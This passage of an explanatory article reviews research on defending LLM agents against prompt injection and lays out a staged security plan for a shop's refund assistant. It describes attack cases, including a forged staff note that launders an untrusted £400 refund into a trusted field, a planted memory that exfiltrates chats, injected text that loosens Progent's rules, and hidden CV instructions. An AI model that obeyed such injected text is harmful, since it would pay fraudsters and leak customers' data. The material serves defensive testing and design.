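*Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason about instructions before it answers. The model lists every instruction it can find, decides whether each one violates the system prompt, and decides which to follow. The training examples place injections in the user's text, in outside data and in both, so the model can't learn to look in only one place.

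Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method resisted an average of 92.5% of attempts to change the model's task, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to make it produce harmful content. Chang and colleagues report no loss of usefulness. They tested seven established attack methods, so the figures can be compared with StruQ's results on simple attacks but not with its results against GCG.

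The remaining 7.5% matters if the model can issue refunds. The method also doesn't solve the problem the shop had under the instruction hierarchy. The forged note doesn't contradict the shop's refund rule, so a model could reason carefully about the note and still approve the refund.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's version of SecAlign on longer and less predictable tasks than those in AgentDojo. The success rate of a fixed attack rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on these tasks. The attack used the same general template on both benchmarks, so even without an adaptive attacker, a good result on one set of tasks did not carry over to another.

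### Can a model ever separate perfectly?

Training has lowered these rates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and may continue to do so. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (June 2026) argue that training can never guarantee a rate of zero. Their argument covers models that convert trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation and process both together, as standard language models do.

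They define a property called semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the developer's instructions, *u* some outside text and *u′* the same content written another way, perhaps in base64. Let *C* be the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. The property requires that

if *u* and *u′* have the same meaning, then *C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u′*)

The proof has three parts:

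1. **The model cannot always tell where text came from.** Suppose an ideal judge sees only an internal representation and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *D*), where *D* measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are. *D* is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At *D* = 0.9, even the ideal judge is wrong 5% of the time.
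2. **Outside text reaches the decision.** A model's attention mechanism combines information from the whole prompt, including the email, into the state from which it produces a tool call. If it did not, the model could not respond to the email at all.
3. **Training covers a finite number of wordings.** People can write the same content in an unlimited number of ways. Correct behaviour on the examples seen in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

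The first part depends on Pant and colleagues' assumption that a model's representations of instructions and user messages overlap, which is hard to check. The words themselves do overlap. With three common tokenisers, 62–82% of the tokens found in instructions also appeared in user messages. But the model's representations also include a word's position and neighbours, which might still distinguish the two sources. Pant and colleagues support their assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, but these use a different measure of distance, which can be modest even for distributions that never overlap, so they don't establish the assumption.

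In many applications, attackers can forge the special tokens that mark data, but StruQ's front end deletes such tokens from incoming text.

The third part is more convincing, but it proves less than Pant and colleagues conclude. They argue that because training cannot guarantee the right decision on an unseen wording, the model fails on that wording. This does not follow, because a model may handle an unseen wording correctly without a guarantee. In their own behavioural test, two small models refused all five attacks.

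Semantic-faithful control is also an imperfect stand-in for security. A model that paid £400 however someone worded the forged note would have this property, because its decision would never depend on the wording. The paper is best read as an argument that no finite amount of training can certify a model against every injection. Pant and colleagues agree that imperfect defences are still useful.

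They exclude three kinds of system from the result: models that encode trusted and untrusted text separately, models with hard barriers in their attention, and systems in which software outside the model authorises actions. The shop's price check belongs to the last group. They also cite *ASIDE*, which, from the first layer on, gives instruction and data tokens different embeddings, as an early example of the separation they want. But different embeddings alone don't stop later layers from mixing information from the email into the decision, and that mixing was the second part of their proof.

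### CaMeL and Progent on fixed attacks

Enforcing security outside the model produced very good early results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues collected the following figures, which the systems' developers published. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

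The extra tokens would hardly matter to the shop. If processing a complaint normally costs 2p in model fees, CaMeL would raise that to less than 6p. The tasks that the agent could no longer finish would cost the shop more, because each would go to Priya. The drop of seven percentage points is about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent could finish.

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, so these figures have the same weakness as the early results for Spotlighting and StruQ. But here an attacker can't get past a correct refund cap by changing the wording, and must instead find a harmful action that the rules allow or a mistake in the rules.

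### An adaptive attack on Progent

One part of Progent does respond to wording, the language model that writes and updates its rules. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues attacked this model with injected text that described the harmful action as harmless, necessary and already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the list of allowed calls. They left Progent in its default setting, which permits such additions.

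They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, combined each task with every attack goal, and repeated the whole study three times:

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
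| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up against the attacks, but the office tasks provide no evidence of this because the agent ignored the attacks in them even without a defence. Without those tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

Surprisingly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would have outweighed any success in loosening the rules. The low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tried only one hand-written template, did not use GCG, and did not test attacks that rely entirely on permitted tools. Their company, LaunchSafe, also builds security tools on the same principle. Still, their result is consistent with the success rates of about 0.5–4.2% that Progent's developers reported for their own adaptive attacks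 with GPT-4o.

In this setup, the protection reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### A broader adaptive test

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with five models. Their attacker is a language model that sees how often each earlier injection worked, suggests why, and writes a new one. It gets six rounds and never sees the defence. The table compares the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack with the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded:

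| Model | No defence: tasks | Attacks | Progent: tasks | Attacks | CaMeL: tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 7.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 34.7% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 16.5% | 78.9% | 4.6% | 38.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 1.8% | 63.2% | 0.5% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

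CaMeL failed rarely, and only on travel tasks. Compared with AgentDojo's fixed attack, the adaptive attacks raised its failure rate on only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.3% to 0.5%. The filter PIGuard did much worse. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

However, CaMeL lost far more usefulness than the seven points its developers reported. This may be partly because o3 is better than these models at writing programs that plan a whole task. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost more than half its completed tasks despite having the best score without a defense, so general ability can't be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues also used only 57 of AgentDojo's tasks. A team considering CaMeL should measure the loss with its own model and tasks instead of assuming it will be seven points.

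The last row weakens the case for building separation first. With no added defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to resist about 7 of the 389 attacks (1.8%). CaMeL reduced that to 2, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 30 percentage points. A stronger attacker might break the model in many more cases, so its resistance isn't equivalent to a rule. Still, a team can't justify a large loss of usefulness with this benchmark alone.

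Two choices made the attacks weaker than a determined attacker's would be. Ma and colleagues required every injection to be new, but a real attacker could reuse one that had worked before. They also prepared the attacks on Progent using a cheaper rule-writing model, then tested them on Progent with its original model. Separately, they ran each test only once, so differences of one or two points mean little.

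Attack success also depended on how fully the user specified the task. With GPT-4o-mini and the PIGuard filter, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, but in 54.2% when the user let outside text decide what to do, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list". The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but filters showed the same pattern with other models. Progent did not show this pattern on the three models that Ma and colleagues examined most closely, partly because it often allowed only read-only tools for such requests. Priya's request to deal with all the new messages also lets outside text decide what to do, so a filter would protect her less on that request than on one she had fully specified.

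### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test more tasks of this kind. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. A typical task takes about seven steps and involves three applications, compared with three or four steps and usually one application in AgentDojo. Every task also includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first.

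With GPT-4o as the agent and a fixed attack, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models. It fixes its program before it reads outside text, and these tasks depend on what that text contains. Its perfect security score means little, because an agent with no tools would have scored the same. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because each group of tasks would need extensive new policies.

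Progent failed for another reason. With more than thirty tools available, its rule-writing model often assigned the wrong permissions, and the mistakes accumulated until the agent could use almost none of the tools late in a task. DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but checks departures from it, kept more than half of the agent's usefulness.

AgentDyn may make these systems look worse than they would in practice, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. At the shop, an agent could ask Priya about a blocked step. But AgentDyn may also overstate the systems' security, because it uses a fixed attack that Li and colleagues acknowledge is weak against the newest models.

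Ma and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacks on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed 6.7% of the users' tasks and let 12.7% of the attacks succeed. ROPE, a newer system, did much better. It traces only the sensitive values in a tool call, such as a payee, and blocks the call if they came from outside text. It completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and reduced attack success from 59.1% to 2.9%. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so a test by another group would be useful. If the result holds, strict rules need not reduce task completion as much as CaMeL's figures suggest.

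The shop's work is more like AgentDojo's. Most complaints follow the same few steps, and the assistant has only a handful of tools. Developers can write a rule about `refund(order, amount)` because both values have a clear meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES rely on this assumption, and that it fails for an agent whose tools are clicks and keystrokes. A rule against clicking a certain point on the screen has no stable meaning, so developers of such agents have to enforce their rules elsewhere, such as on the web requests the clicks produce.

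### What a working check lets through

Even a check that works exactly as written has gaps. One is that an attacker can supply the values used in an allowed action. In a banking task from AutoDojo, a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed an injected command from the bill, but it missed a version written as an ordinary billing notice with a new account number. A rule that only checked whether payments were allowed would also have let this one through, because the user had asked for a payment. The rule would also need to restrict who could receive the money.

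Information can leak through an agent's behaviour as well as through its messages. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system. In one, an attacker causes an error that depends on private data. If the error stops the program before a step that outsiders can observe, they can learn something about the data from the missing step. CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent misleading text, so its rules would not stop a false summary from persuading Priya to make a payment herself.

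Trust labels can be wrong too, and the developers may have been right when they chose them. Suppose the shop runs CaMeL with the refund policy from earlier, which rejects an amount only if it is untrusted and exceeds the order price. Each order has a staff note. Only employees could write these notes at first, so the developers labelled the field trusted. Later they let the assistant save summaries of customers' emails there. The attack then goes like this:

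1. A customer writes that management has agreed to a £400 refund on his £12 phone case. Priya asks the assistant to save a summary. The summary repeats the claim and carries the untrusted label, but the policy allows it because saving a note moves no money.
2. The database stores the words of the summary without the label.
3. The customer later asks where his money is, and Priya asks the assistant to pay whatever the notes say the shop agreed.
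4. The assistant runs this program:

```
order  = lookup_order(5120)
agreed = quarantined_llm(
    "What refund did we agree?",
    order.staff_note,
    output = money)
refund(order, agreed)
```

5. The interpreter finds the note in a trusted field, so it labels the £400 trusted. The policy allows the refund, and the payment provider sends the money.

A model that resisted injection better might not have helped, because the quarantined model correctly reported the £400 written in the note. The developers could store labels in the database, or treat every field that the assistant can write to as untrusted. They could also cap refunds regardless of the label, but this would block Priya's goodwill payments.

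*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's Mac app. The app treated its stored memories as a reliable record of the user's wishes, but text in an outside document could add to them. An attacker could plant a memory that made the app send all the user's later conversations to an outside server.

### Attacking the labels and rules

The 300 malicious emails would probably have missed the staff note, because the attack doesn't depend on clever wording and takes effect only after the assistant saves a summary and reads it back. A shop that builds separation therefore still needs adversarial testing, but with different targets. Narisetty and colleagues propose attackers who know the policy and try to forge the source of information, win a person's approval or find side channels. The shop could turn this into five tests:

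- **Follow a value from every entrance.** The testers put a distinctive number, such as £417, in an email, a delivery note and a photograph. They have the assistant save it, reload it and pass it to another tool, and check that it still carries the untrusted label whenever it reaches a tool call.
- **Remove a label on purpose.** A safe system treats unlabelled information as untrusted. If a refund goes through because a label is missing, one forgotten field could cause the same failure after launch.
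- **Look for harm within the rules.** The testers assume that the attacker chooses every tool call and list the worst things that the policy permits. One refund of £12 may be acceptable, but a hundred in an hour may not be.
- **Try to loosen the rules.** If a language model writes or updates the policy, the testers give it text claiming that someone has already approved a forbidden action.
- **Change a secret and compare.** The testers run the same task twice with different private data and record everything an outsider could observe, including replies, web requests, errors and delays. Differences that persist when they repeat both runs may reveal a leak.

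Most of these tests examine ordinary code and need few attempts. The fourth needs more, because the rule-writing model's output may vary between runs. The testers should also run last month's honest complaints through the finished system and count how many it completes, how many it blocks and how often it needs Priya's approval. If half of them need her approval, she may start approving requests without reading them and could let the next forged note through.

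## What to do first when time is short

The shop's two developers have ten working days before launch. They could spend all of them on either tracing labels or writing forged notes and still not finish. Most official guidance describes what a finished system should have and leaves the order of work to the reader.

### What published guidance puts first

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, began in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and became a European Standard in December. It groups 13 principles into five phases, from design to disposal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance on agents from six agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. OWASP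 published its latest list of risks in August.

| Guidance | Where it sets an order | Where it only lists measures |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Assess the risks when deciding whether to build; test before release and before deployment; test again after major updates | Within each of the five phases |
| OWASP | A ranking of ten risks; graduated steps against leaks of sensitive information | Under most of the ten risks |
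| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Security prerequisites before any agent; low-risk tasks first; more access and autonomy in stages | Within design, development, deployment and operation |

The phases of the European standard imply a rough order. It places limits on permissions in the design phase, testing in development and logging in maintenance. The words "shall" and "should" indicate how binding each measure is, not which to do first. For example, an operator "shall" test before deployment and "should" use independent testers. Operators may weigh the cost of each control against their tolerance for risk, so two companies could both follow the standard and start with different measures.

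David C aligned his advice for the NCSC with the earlier specification. His four steps are awareness, secure design, making injection harder, and monitoring. Limits in ordinary code are part of the secure design step, and marking untrusted text comes later. He doesn't list adversarial testing as a separate step, although the specification's successor requires testing before deployment.

OWASP's ranking orders risks by importance, not by how long each one takes to fix. According to the security company Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners' votes carry three-quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest. Improper output handling, ranked tenth, includes screens that automatically load outside images named in a model's reply. The shop could turn that feature off in minutes, so it should do this on the first morning, before starting on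 most of the nine higher-ranked risks. OWASP's general advice does offer some direction, which is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

The joint guidance comes closest to setting out an order of steps. Its appendix lists what an organisation needs before it introduces any agent, including least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, threat modelling and a tested plan for incidents. Red teaming appears only later, among the measures for development and operation. The agencies say they put containment ahead of efficiency because gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

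That reasoning creates a problem for the agencies' own plan, which tells operators to use continuous evaluation to decide when an agent should get more access. Operators would then have to justify each expansion with evidence that the agencies consider weak. The plan makes sense if every stage has a limit that keeps the harm from a wrong decision tolerable, which is another reason to build the limits first.

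The joint guidance might rule out the support assistant if read strictly. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and this one handles customers' addresses and pays out money. They also suggest looking for simpler ways to do repetitive work. A web form with an order number and a "damaged" button would handle Tom's complaint about his kettle without a language model, and the developers could build one in a day or two. If most complaints fit the form, the developers would have to justify the assistant by the remaining complaints alone.

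### Comparing measures by the day

A team short of time should compare measures by the expected loss each one avoids per day of work. Total loss avoided is a poor guide on its own, because a measure that takes three weeks may use up the time for five others that together would have avoided more loss.

Suppose 100 malicious emails reach the support assistant in its first month, and each independently has a 2% chance of success. If one works, its sender repeats the trick overnight and collects 125 refunds of £400, a total of £50,000, before anyone notices. These numbers are invented, but 2% is plausible. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to two public competitions achieved their goal. The shop's rate could be much higher or lower, depending on the model, the defences and the attackers.

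With *p* for the chance of success per attempt, *n* for the number of attempts and *L* for the loss if any attempt succeeds,

expected loss = *L* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] = £50,000 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ £43,400

The developers could spend three days testing and rewording the prompt, which would cut the success rate to 0.5% (again, an invented figure). Or they could spend half a day writing code that stops all automatic refunds once the total reaches £1,000, until Priya has reviewed them.

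| Work done | Days | Chance that any attack succeeds | Loss if one does | Expected loss | Loss avoided per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87% | £50,000 | £43,400 | – |
| Prompt testing | 3 | 39% | £50,000 | £19,700 | £7,900 |
| Cap on total refunds | 0.5 | 87% | £1,000 | £870 | £85,000 |
| Both | 3.5 | 39% | £1,000 | £390 | £12,300 |

The cap removes 98% of the expected loss, even though it doesn't make an attack less likely. Three days of prompt testing would save £23,700 without the cap but less than £500 with it, which is probably less than the developers' pay. If they tested first and then ran out of time, the shop would launch with an expected loss of £19,700.

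Besides testing prompts, the shop could lower the success rate by switching to a more resistant model. If that took half a day and cut the rate to 0.5%, it would avoid about £47,000 in losses per day of work, not counting any increase in model fees. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human worker would, but adds that using one isn't always feasible or cost-effective.

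The cap can delay legitimate refunds, which the table doesn't account for. On a busy day, these might reach £1,000 by mid-afternoon, and customers would then have to wait for Priya. An attacker could also trigger the cap on purpose to delay everyone else's refunds. The developers can look up the shop's largest daily refund total from the past year and set the cap somewhat above it. Even with a £3,000 cap, the expected loss would be only £2,600.

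### If the cap has a bug, or the harm has no price limit

The inputs to this calculation are guesses, so the developers should change them and see whether the order survives.

| Situation | No work | Prompt testing | Cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | £43,400 | £19,700 | £870 | £390 |
| Attackers send 1,000 emails | £50,000 | £49,700 | £1,000 | £990 |
| 25% chance that the assistant is vulnerable at all | £12,500 | £10,800 | £250 | £220 |
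| 10% chance that the cap does not work | £43,400 | £19,700 | £5,100 | £2,300 |
| Half the loss comes from leaked data | £43,400 | £19,700 | £22,600 | £10,200 |
| All the loss comes from leaked data | £43,400 | £19,700 | £43,400 | £19,700 |

Lowering an attack's success rate does almost nothing against attackers who keep trying. If they send 1,000 emails, each with a 0.5% chance of success, they still have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so three days of testing would save about £300.

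The third row replaces the single success rate for every attempt with a 75% chance that the assistant resists all these attacks and a 25% chance that each attempt succeeds 8% of the time. The average success rate is still 2%, but the expected loss is much smaller. Prompt testing, which here cuts the 8% rate to 2%, also becomes less useful, because an attacker with 100 tries will probably get through a weak assistant at either rate.

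A bug in the cap matters more. For example, the code might reset its counter whenever the software restarts, or count refunds separately for each conversation. A 10% chance of such a bug raises the expected loss from £870 to £5,100. The best remedy is to test the cap. If half a day of forced calls, including one after a restart, reduces the chance of a bug to 1%, the expected loss falls to £1,300. Three days of prompt testing instead would reduce it to £2,300. The cap would leave the shop worse off than prompt testing does only if its chance of failing were above 44%, and prompt testing would avoid more loss per day only if that chance were above 91%.

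The last two rows cover harm that a refund cap can't limit. If half the £50,000 comes from a leak of customers' addresses, prompt testing leaves a slightly smaller expected loss than the cap does, but it takes six times as long. The developers should still build the cap first, then spend the remaining days on the leak. If all the harm comes from the leak, the cap is useless and prompt testing looks like the better choice.

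But a leak usually depends on some other permission. Suppose the developers could spend one day restricting order lookups to the sender's own purchases, with a 10% chance that a bug leaves the leak open. That would cut the expected loss to £4,300, avoiding £39,000 of loss per day of work. Prompt testing comes first only when nothing is left to cap or remove.

In an average, a certain loss of £500 and a 1% chance of losing £50,000 also count as equally bad. The second is worse for a small shop that would go bankrupt after losing £50,000, so a limit on the worst outcome is worth more to that shop than the table shows.

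### Long tests of a design that may change

A team should not buy a long test of something it is about to rebuild. Suppose the developers are still deciding whether to split the assistant into a model that reads emails and ordinary code that pays refunds. They think there is a 70% chance that they will, and the split would void the results of a three-day prompt test. The expected amount of useful work is then

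3 days × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9 days

The same discount reduces the loss avoided from the £7,900 per day in the earlier table to about £2,400, because most of the time the developers would be improving a prompt they were going to throw away. If they make the decision first, none of the three days' work is wasted.

A test can escape this discount in two ways. It may examine a part that will survive the redesign, as forced calls to the payment code probably would. Or it may help the team decide what to build, in which case the redesign is the result of the test and doesn't waste it. Let *r* be the chance that a redesign voids a test of *d* days, and let *s* be the chance that the test saves the team from a mistaken build of *b* days. On time alone, the test is worth doing early if

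*s* × *b* > *r* × *d*

An early attack test should be short. A half-day test with a 70% chance of being void wastes 0.35 days on average. If it has a 10% chance of sparing the developers a mistaken five-day build, it saves half a day on average, which outweighs the loss. A three-day test with the same chance of being void wastes 2.1 days on average and would need a 42% chance of preventing the same mistake to break even.

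### One day

In a single day, developers can remove the worst outcomes and check that they are gone, but they don't have time to redesign anything or measure a low attack success rate.

| Time | Step | Purpose | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | List the inputs, data and actions | Find who can write each piece of text and what each tool can do | The list accounts for every piece of text in one complete logged prompt, and for every tool in the settings |
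| 3 hours | Cut permissions | Reduce the worst outcome | The owner accepts, in writing, the worst that each remaining tool can do |
| 1 hour | Separate untrusted content | Keep one customer's text away from another's case | Each run contains one customer's text, inside marks |
| 2 hours | Attack the assembled system | Catch missing limits and easy leaks | Every forbidden call fails, and each entrance has received a few forged notes |
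| 30 minutes | Log and monitor | Notice an attacker who is still practising | A forbidden call sends an alert to a person |
| 30 minutes | Release, restrict or hold | Make the decision explicit | Someone with authority signs it |

The logged prompt in the first step is more reliable than the developers' memory because it includes the delivery note even if nobody thought of it. Once the developers have the list, they can check it against the lethal trifecta or Meta's Rule of Two in a few minutes.

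Most of the three hours for permissions would go to the refund cap and the lookup restriction. The change to image loading takes minutes. ETSI also says developers should manage the risk from abilities the product doesn't need, such as a model's ability to read images when the application uses only text. If the assistant can settle complaints without customers' photographs, the shop can stop sending them to the model and remove that route of attack entirely.

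The developers should spend only an hour on separation because no prompt change they can make in a day will stop a determined attacker. David C says that even wrapping outside content in XML tags can help, and the tags take minutes to add. If the developers start comparing five versions of the warning text, they should move on.

Two hours of attacks can show that `refund(order=5120, amount=400)` still moves money, which matters most on the first day. That isn't enough time to establish that forged notes rarely work.

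The joint guidance recommends that agents have no write access to their own logs, because an attacker who took control of an agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

When the day ends, the shop can release the assistant if every forbidden call failed and the owner accepts the remaining loss. If the refund cap isn't ready, the shop can restrict the assistant to drafts, with Priya paying refunds herself. It should hold the launch if nobody has been able to remove the assistant's access to something the shop can't risk losing. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing LLM applications, recommends reporting untested categories as untested so that nobody counts them as passes. The owner should see a list of these categories before signing.

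### One week

Five days are enough to change both the design and the permissions. The developers still cut permissions first, because that takes little time and protects the shop if the redesign runs late.

| Time | Step | Purpose | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | List inputs, data and actions, and sort last month's complaints by type | Decide which abilities the assistant needs | The developers know how many complaints need a refund, a lookup or a free-text reply |
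| 1 day | Cut permissions and force calls to every tool | Limit the loss before the design work starts | Every limit holds after a restart and for repeated calls |
| 1½ days | Separate reading from acting | Let an email change only a short form about its own order | Last month's complaints run through, and Priya can handle the share that the form can't |
| 1 day | Attack the assembled system from end to end | Find routes that the builders missed | Half a day passes without a new kind of failure, or a failure requires a redesign |
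| Half a day | Log, set alerts and add an off switch | Shorten the time between an attack and a response | Priya can turn off refunds without calling a developer |
| Half a day | Repair, repeat the failed cases and decide | Avoid launching with an untested fix | Every successful attack now fails in five runs |

The stopping test for the attack step counts kinds of failure, so ten undeserved refunds obtained by rewording the same delivery note count as one finding. If that finding requires a redesign, further attacks on the old design would be an instance of the 70% problem described above.

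Code should decide which cases go to Priya. The joint guidance recommends that designers or operators make that decision, never the agent. A forged note that can make a model pay £400 can also make it skip the check by a person. The agencies also recommend that an agent stop and ask a person when it is unsure. At the shop, an order number that doesn't match the sender, a missing label or an incomplete form would send the complaint to Priya.

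In one of the agencies' examples, a support agent checks its permissions once at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use the agent's account tools, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop could make the same mistake by checking that an order belongs to the sender only when a run begins. A developer can use the forced calls to test for this by starting a run with one customer's order and, halfway through, asking the refund tool to refund another customer's order.

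The week's work should also include a limit on model fees. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth in OWASP's list, and Invicti reports that OWASP now recommends spending caps because a few carefully written requests can be very expensive. Limiting the number of emails wouldn't be enough, since a single email could keep the assistant running for hours.

The shop has ten days, so it could finish this plan and then spend the second week running the assistant on real mail in drafts-only mode. Priya would compare each draft with the original email. By launch, the developers would have a week of logs and would know how often she corrected the assistant.

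### One month

With a month, the shop can restore the application's abilities in stages, as the joint guidance recommends, and pay testers to attempt attacks that take several days.

| Days | Step | Purpose | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Follow the one-week plan and release drafts only | Get useful work from the assistant at low risk | Priya is using it on ordinary mail |
| 6–8 | Separate stored data | Stop untrusted text from becoming trusted in the database | A distinctive number from an email keeps its label through every save and reload |
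| 9–10 | Read the logs | Choose which permission is worth restoring | The developers can state the time it would save and the most it could lose |
| 11–14 | Attack with adaptive tools and an outside tester | Find what the builders would not think of | Two days produce only variants of known failures, or a failure requires a redesign |
| 15–16 | Repair, then rerun old attacks and honest complaints | Catch regressions and lost usefulness | Old attacks fail in five runs each, and the assistant still completes as many complaints |
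| 17 | Rehearse an incident | Make sure someone can stop the damage | Priya can turn off refunds, and a developer can restore the last good version |
| 18–20 | Restore small refunds for a tenth of the mail | Check the real payment path under a limit | Three days pass without an unexplained refund, or one occurs and the shop goes back to drafts |

The four days of attacks come in the third week because the design has settled by then. Before that, the team may learn from the logs that customers write in ways the form can't handle, and the work on stored data changes what the assistant can treat as trusted. Attacks in the first week would have tested a system that was substantially different by day 11. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills, and an outsider is most useful at this stage, after the builders have run out of their own ideas.

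The three days of live refunds prove little about security, because a tenth of the mail in that time might contain no malicious email. They can reveal ordinary faults, such as a payment provider that accepts the same refund twice. The cap makes the experiment affordable, and the shop should keep it in place while gradually widening the experiment.

The team can also use the expected loss to decide when to stop testing. With a working cap and the original numbers, perfect testing could save at most £870. If two developers cost the shop £600 a day (another invented figure), a fourth day of attacks on refunds alone would be hard to justify. Testing for leaks should continue for longer, because the cap doesn't protect against them.

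At the end of the month, the shop decides again whether to release small refunds to everyone, restrict the assistant to drafts for another month, or withdraw it. The shop should also write down which changes will trigger the next test.

### When a short attack test comes first

If a system is already live, its design exists, so a test is less likely to be wasted, and every day of delay has a cost. In the original example, 100 emails over 20 working days means five a day, and an expected loss of about £4,800 on the first day. If the shop already knows that refunds have no cap, it should add one before testing anything. But a live assistant may have thirty tools that customers and staff rely on, and removing them all would also cause harm. Half a day of attacks on a copy of the system can show which tool to switch off that afternoon. Someone should search the existing logs at the same time,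 because an attacker may have found the weakness first.

A shop that rents a finished support assistant can't redesign it by splitting it into two models or adding an interpreter. It can only choose settings, withhold access or refuse to buy, and it can use a short attack test, with the vendor's permission, to decide which. ETSI recommends that developers share their test findings with the companies that run their systems, so the shop should ask for those first and spend its own half-day testing what they leave out, particularly its own data and permissions. If a forged note in a trial account gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address and no setting prevents it, the shop can stop testing and either withhold access or refuse to buy.

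Testing is part of the design work when developers are choosing between two designs. Suppose each design would take five days to build, and the developers think there is a 30% chance that their favourite will turn out badly and need replacing. That puts an average of 1.5 days of work at risk. If half a day of attacks on rough versions of both would expose the bad choice two times out of three, it would save an average of one day of building. The losing design's results are useful only for making the choice. The same reasoning applies to choosing between models. Either way, the candidates need to be tested with the same attacks and the same honest complaints.

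When the harm lies in the text an application produces, cutting permissions does not prevent it. For the recruiter's CV-scoring tool, the first step is therefore to find out how easily a hidden sentence can raise a score. Practitioners seem to underrate misleading output. Invicti reports that misinformation had the widest gap of any risk in OWASP's list, ranking near the bottom of the practitioners' vote but near the top of the incident data.

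The recruiter could take 40 real CVs, add a hidden instruction to a copy of each, and run both sets through the tool in a morning. If 12 of the altered copies move from rejection to interview, the recruiter shouldn't let the tool decide who gets an interview. Having a person read every recommended CV would catch the candidates who cheated, but not recover the honest ones they displaced. Someone would also have to read the rejected CVs to find those, and the recruiter bought the tool to avoid that work.
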